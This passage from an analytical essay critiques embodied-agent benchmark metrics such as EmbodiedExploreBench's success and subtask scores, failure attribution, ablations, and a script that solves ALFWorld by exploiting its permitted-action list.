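| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 179 | 58.3% | 75.1% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 162 | 52.8% | 69.6% | 36% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4.8 percentage points on subtask completion but trails it by 2.0 points on success. The designers conclude that handling individual requirements well is not enough to finish a task. This holds for agents like the invented policies A and B, but the two models' results are weak evidence for it because the gap in success is only six tasks.

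Both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired test is appropriate. It uses only the tasks that exactly one model completed. Let $b$ be the number that only GPT-6 Astra completed and $c$ the number that only Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed. The paper gives totals and not each model's result on each task, so readers know that $b - c = 6$ but can't run the test without $b$ and $c$. If the models were equally good, each of the $b + c$ tasks would be equally likely to have been completed by either one. With $b = 33$ and $c = 27$, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time. With $b = 7$ and $c = 1$, it would still occur 7% of the time. The gap would be significant at the usual 5% level only if GPT-6 Astra had completed every task that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did and six more, which is very unlikely for two models from different companies.

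For subtask completion, the same test would use the difference between the two models' fractions on each task. The 4.8-point gap would be statistically significant if those differences had a standard deviation below about 43 points, which is plausible but not certain. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that tasks in the same scene may be easy or hard for similar reasons. GPT-6 Sol completed 169, 162 and 167 tasks at three image resolutions, a spread as large as the gap between the two models.

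The two measures rank 60 of the 66 pairs among the 12 models in the same order. They rank five pairs in opposite orders, and the remaining pair is tied on success. In four of the five reversals, the numbers of tasks the two models completed differ by at most six. In the fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 16 more tasks than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but scored one point lower on subtasks. The choice of measure therefore matters little for telling strong models from weak ones, but it can change the order of models with similar scores, as the choice of average did in Butter-Bench.

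GPT-6 Astra's low partial credit may come partly from stopping early. In half of its failed tasks (61 of 122), it received none of the replies it needed from other characters, compared with about a third for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, the agent had to find out when a night inspection team would gather. GPT-6 Astra failed to reach the right person, stopped after 12 decisions and said truthfully that it could not confirm the time. Gemini 4 Argon had a similar problem but walked to a crosswalk stripe next to the person and got the answer. An agent that keeps trying has more chances to earn partial credit, even if it never finishes the task. Whether users would prefer persistence to an early, honest report of failure depends on how much the delay matters to them.

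### Which skill looks weakest

The choice of measure also affects which weaknesses the models appear to have. The benchmark's tasks fall into five categories. Nine of the 12 models did worst on tasks that require memory when scored by success rate, but ten did worst on visual search when scored by subtask completion. Gemini 4 Argon had its lowest success rate on following routes (56.5%), yet it completed 81.1% of the subtasks there, its third-best result by that measure.

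A developer would work on memory if guided by the success rates, but on visual search if guided by the subtask rates. The success rates are the safer guide here because the annotators divided the visual search tasks in a way that leaves little room for partial credit. However, success rates are also biased against categories with more requirements per task.

The designers' claim that memory separates the models more than other abilities do holds up better. Without GPT-6 Luna, which did far worse than the rest, success rates on memory tasks span 52 points and subtask rates span 32 points, both larger spreads than in any other category.

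### Why late stages take the blame

A subtask that an agent never reached usually counts as failed, so failure rates tend to rise towards the end of a task even if the later stages are no harder. This is easy to see in *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), which reports only five runs for each of three models. Its simulated hospital chores have five subtasks, each of which depends on the state left by the previous one, and a run ends at the first failure.

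| Subtask | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Failure rate, all 15 runs | Failure rate, runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 87% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 87% | 0% |

The last subtask ties for the worst failure rate when all 15 runs are counted, including those that never reached it, although no run that reached it failed it. The first subtask's instructions spell out every command, so the task becomes difficult only at the second.

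Dividing by the number of runs that reached a stage removes this distortion but leaves very few runs at the end, and those runs are not a random sample. Both runs that reached the fifth subtask were on the same chore, counting surgical instruments, so their success is not evidence about the last stage of the other two chores.

EmbodiedExploreBench continues after a failed subtask, but later subtasks often need information from earlier ones. In one task, Qwen3.8-Max had to find out what to inspect at a roadside shelter, inspect it and report back. It never got the instructions because it was too far from the person who had them. It then reported that the roof, posts and bench were intact, when the task called for details of the backrest and the canopy supports. The recipient thanked it, and the agent took this as confirmation that the task was complete. The factual subtasks count as failures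 of inspection or reporting, even though the problem began when the agent missed the instructions.

To compare later stages fairly, the designers selected the 105 tasks in which all six models in their detailed analysis had received every necessary reply by the 40th decision. Each model then had at least 60 decisions left in which to finish the task. The last column shows the remaining tasks.

| | All 307 tasks | The 105 common tasks | The other 202 tasks |
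|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 (67%) | 87 (83%) | 120 (59%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 191 (62%) | 82 (78%) | 109 (54%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 185 (60%) | 88 (84%) | 97 (48%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 162 (53%) | 82 (78%) | 80 (40%) |
| Kimi K3 | 132 (43%) | 73 (70%) | 59 (29%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 130 (42%) | 70 (67%) | 60 (30%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon finish equally often on the common tasks, so Gemini's overall lead of 22 tasks comes entirely from the other 202. Qwen3.8-Max, which trails Claude Opus 5.5 overall, also matches it on the common tasks. These four models seem to differ more in how well they get information than in how well they use it. DeepSeek and Kimi still trail by 9 to 18 tasks, so they also have trouble after the conversations end.

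This comparison favors easy tasks, because it includes a task only if all six models collected its information quickly. The results may not hold for harder tasks, where the information could be more complicated to use. Adding a weaker model would shrink the set of tasks further and could change how the models rank. The models are also in different situations once they have all the replies. One may have 90 decisions left and be standing next to the recipient, while another has 60 left and is lost.

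Butter-Bench and EviCraft avoided this selection in some stages by starting every agent from the same prepared state. Jena and colleagues plan to run each failed subtask alone, from a state that a scripted robot has set up correctly, with any facts from earlier stages restated. If the agent still fails, the subtask itself is too hard, but if it passes, the problem lies in what it carried over from earlier stages. They have not yet published results from this check.

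### Tracing a failure to its source

GPT-6 Astra reviewed all 100 of Gemini 4 Argon's failed runs on EmbodiedExploreBench and assigned each to one of four causes. It attributed 63% to earlier errors that spread to later stages, 15% to errors in the environment or the tools, 12% to the agent's interaction with its surroundings and 10% to direct decision errors. The 63% figure supports the suspicion that late stages get too much blame. But that category only describes how a failure developed. It doesn't identify the original error, which could itself have been a bad decision or a faulty tool, so an engineer would need a second label for that error in those 63 runs.

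There is also reason to doubt how well a model can make these judgments. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 270 failed runs, 163 from simulated household robots and the rest from computer-use agents. Two people independently marked the source of each failure, defined as the earliest contributing error that the agent did not later correct. After a model reviewed their work, they agreed on a reference answer.

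The best overall setup, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the records and images, scored 39 out of 100 for locating the source of the error, on a scale where naming the exact step earns 100 and naming the next step earns 25. It identified which of nine types the error belonged to in 33% of runs. Its accounts of how the error spread scored 85 out of 100 for consistency with the evidence, but only 15 for matching the events in the reference and 3 for matching the links between them. The explanations were plausible but usually differed from the ones people had agreed on. GPT-6 Astra is a newer model and may do better, but a person needs to check the 63% figure before anyone relies on it.

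Even a correct diagnosis may not explain the whole failure. Zhao and colleagues restarted failed runs just before the source error and told the agent what had gone wrong. Five models succeeded in only 31% of these attempts, and adding the evidence and the later consequences to the explanation raised this to 32%. One agent had kept looking for a can in the wrong place. After the correction it found the can, but put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. Fixing the earliest error often uncovers another that the agent hadn't got far enough to make in the original run.

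### One failure counted against several abilities

Developers also want to know which ability an agent lacks. In EmbodiedExploreBench, annotators label each subtask with every ability it requires, choosing from visual perception, spatial understanding, memory, reasoning, action and communication. For example, describing an object in a later report requires both perception and memory. As in MineExplorer, a failed subtask counts once against each of its labels.

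Suppose a benchmark has 100 subtasks that require perception, and 50 of them also require memory. An agent perceives everything correctly but forgets what it saw in 20 of those 50, and it passes all the other subtasks. Its 40% failure rate for memory is accurate, but its failure rate for perception is 20% when it should be zero. Late subtasks make this distortion worse, because reports tend to come at the end and to be labeled as requiring memory and communication, so failures that began earlier also count against those abilities.

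The six models in this analysis were tested on several kinds of subtask, and their average accuracy was lowest on those that require memory or spatial understanding. The designers note that these rates show which requirements went unmet, and that finding the error behind a failure means examining the run itself. The result is a reasonable guide to which requirements are hard, but it doesn't show that poor memory caused the failures.

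Counting mistakes instead of subtasks has a similar weakness. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), several language models classified every mistake in failed runs as a new fault or a consequence of an earlier one. Action mistakes were the most common, but only 35% were new faults, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes and 74% of memory mistakes. A developer relying on a simple count would try to fix the agent's actions, even though many of the faults began in its beliefs.

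One way to avoid this double counting is to attribute each failure to a single ability. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes CanTest, a method for testing navigation agents that takes this approach. CanTest first uses automatic checks to find errors in each ability. It then uses counterfactual reasoning to decide which errors caused the failure, and attributes the failure to the earliest of these. The drawback is that it ignores any later error that would have caused the failure by itself.

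*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids overlapping labels by testing each skill with separate questions. Its 4,469 questions about images and videos cover 14 skills, such as pointing at an object, planning a path and predicting the next action. A wrong answer about a path counts only against path planning, and earlier mistakes can't affect it because each question starts from a correct situation. GPT-5, the best of the 20 models tested, scored 52%, compared with 89% for people on a subset of the questions. Most of the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores matter less now than the method.

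Testing each ability with separate questions does not completely isolate it. When the researchers examined GPT-4o's errors, they traced 55% to perception, 22% to reasoning and the rest to a mixture. Perception errors caused many wrong answers to questions meant to test reasoning. In one case, the model confused a magazine with a poster and therefore got its position wrong.

Skill scores may also be a poor guide to performance on a whole task. The benchmark includes 35 household episodes, each split into a chain of questions, and a model passes an episode only if it answers every question correctly. The published scores work out to an average of 38% over the 14 skills for InternVL3-8B and 34% for the larger InternVL3-14B, yet the smaller model passed 3 episodes and the larger one passed 10. With only 35 episodes, chance could explain much of that gap, but the skill averages did not predict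 it. The episodes are still easier than real execution in one respect, because the agent's earlier answers don't change the situations it faces later.

Qi and colleagues also tested their diagnosis by giving GPT-5 tools that locate objects, estimate depth and track spatial relations. Its score rose by 9 points, with the largest gains in pointing, drawing boxes around objects and judging trajectories, as one would expect if perception was the bottleneck. This is better evidence than labeling the model's errors, because the researchers measured the effect of adding the tools.

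### Changing one component at a time

EmbodiedExploreBench reports similar experiments on two models. In the normal setup, an agent has to discover much of the layout as it goes. When GPT-6 Sol received a complete map of the named places at the start, its success rate rose from 52.8% to 73.0%, and its average number of decisions per task fell from 54 to 35. This 20-point gain is larger than the 15-point gap between the first- and sixth-ranked models.

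Gemini 4 Argon had no map and might have gained just as much from one, so this result doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is better. Still, the result suggests that someone who plans to use a robot in a building with a good floor plan may learn little from a ranking of agents that had to explore.

The same map helped GPT-6 Luna much less, raising its success rate from 14.0% to 19.2%. Luna presumably has other weaknesses that stop it from finishing even when it knows where to go. How much missing spatial information contributes to failure therefore depends on the agent's other abilities. A developer who tested the map only on Luna might conclude that exploration hardly matters.

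Removing the "Go To" command had the opposite effect. This command takes an agent to a named place in one step, in many tasks by teleporting. Without it, GPT-6 Sol's success rate fell by 15.0 points and GPT-6 Luna's by 9.5, to less than 5%. The agents still received the coordinates of their targets, so most of the loss comes from having to steer there themselves. Disabling a tool for approaching objects in the camera image had a smaller effect.

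These results mean that the success rate measures the combination of model, tools and information, though tables usually list it under the model's name. They also show that the subtasks depended closely on the interface. Some subtask checks had required the agent to use "Go To", so an agent that walked to the right place without it would have failed. The designers had to replace these with checks of the agent's path.

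The map shows the agent where things are, but it also shortens the run and leaves the agent with less to remember. Any of these three effects could cause the gain. Separating them would take further runs, for example with a map that the agent sees only once.

### A script that solves every game

A high score can also mislead readers about what an agent can do. ALFWorld turns ALFRED's household tasks into text games, and agents trained on it complete about 90% of the tasks. Researchers have taken this as evidence that the agents look for objects, notice them and keep track of what their actions do. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested that assumption with a simple script.

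To put a clean bowl in a cabinet, the script searches the places where bowls were most common in the training games, in a fixed order, until it finds one. It then follows a standard sequence of taking the bowl, cleaning it and placing it in the cabinet. The script solved all 134 games in unfamiliar rooms, while the expert program that comes with the benchmark solved 90%.

The script doesn't need to read the description of the room. At every step, the game also gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and "take bowl" appears on the list only if there is a bowl. A version of the script that read only this list also solved all 134 games. When the researchers added false "take" actions at every stop, this version solved 19% of them.

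They then altered the games for agents that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows three of these agents, each named after its training method and its size in billions of parameters.

| Success on the 134 games | PPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | GiGPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal games | 51% | 60% | 92% |
| Descriptions blank | 25% | 19% | 75% |
| False actions on the list | 43% | 49% | 84% |
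| Both of these changes | 10% | 7% | 24% |
| 30% of object-handling actions fail silently | 42% | 52% | 87% |
| A false hint about where the object is | 34% | 39% | 65% |

The strongest agent solved three quarters of the games without seeing any descriptions, so its normal score of 92% is not evidence that it needs to observe the room. Its success fell to 24% when both sources of information were poor, so it is not just following a fixed routine either. It can evidently use either source, and the normal score does not show which one it relies on.

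The agent also paid little attention to whether its actions worked. When an action silently failed, it tried again in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually discovered the problem when the next action was impossible, and finished after about seven extra steps. Its success rate barely fell, so neither the normal score nor this altered one reveals the habit. On a physical robot, carrying on as if the gripper held a can it had failed to pick up could have much worse consequences.

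Altering the games can also change how two agents compare. The GRPO agent led the PPO agent by ten points in the normal games, but with blank descriptions it solved 25 games and the PPO agent solved 34. In a separate set of 140 games in familiar rooms, the two were nearly level with blank descriptions (32 and 33). The GRPO agent's lead in normal games seems to depend on reading the descriptions, which is a strength.

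Splitting the tasks into subtasks would not have exposed any of this. The script finds, takes, cleans and places the bowl, so it would earn every point, including any labelled "visual search". A designer can check what a subtask requires by running a simple script on it, and can publish the script's score alongside the agents'. If the script passes, the subtask does not test the ability it is labelled with.

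The agents tested on the altered games never encountered false actions or silent failures in training, so a drop in success may reflect unfamiliarity as much as a failure to observe. Chen and Chen propose training a comparison agent on altered games to separate the two explanations. They also tested only small open models, with one run per game, so their figures may not apply to the much stronger models in EmbodiedExploreBench.
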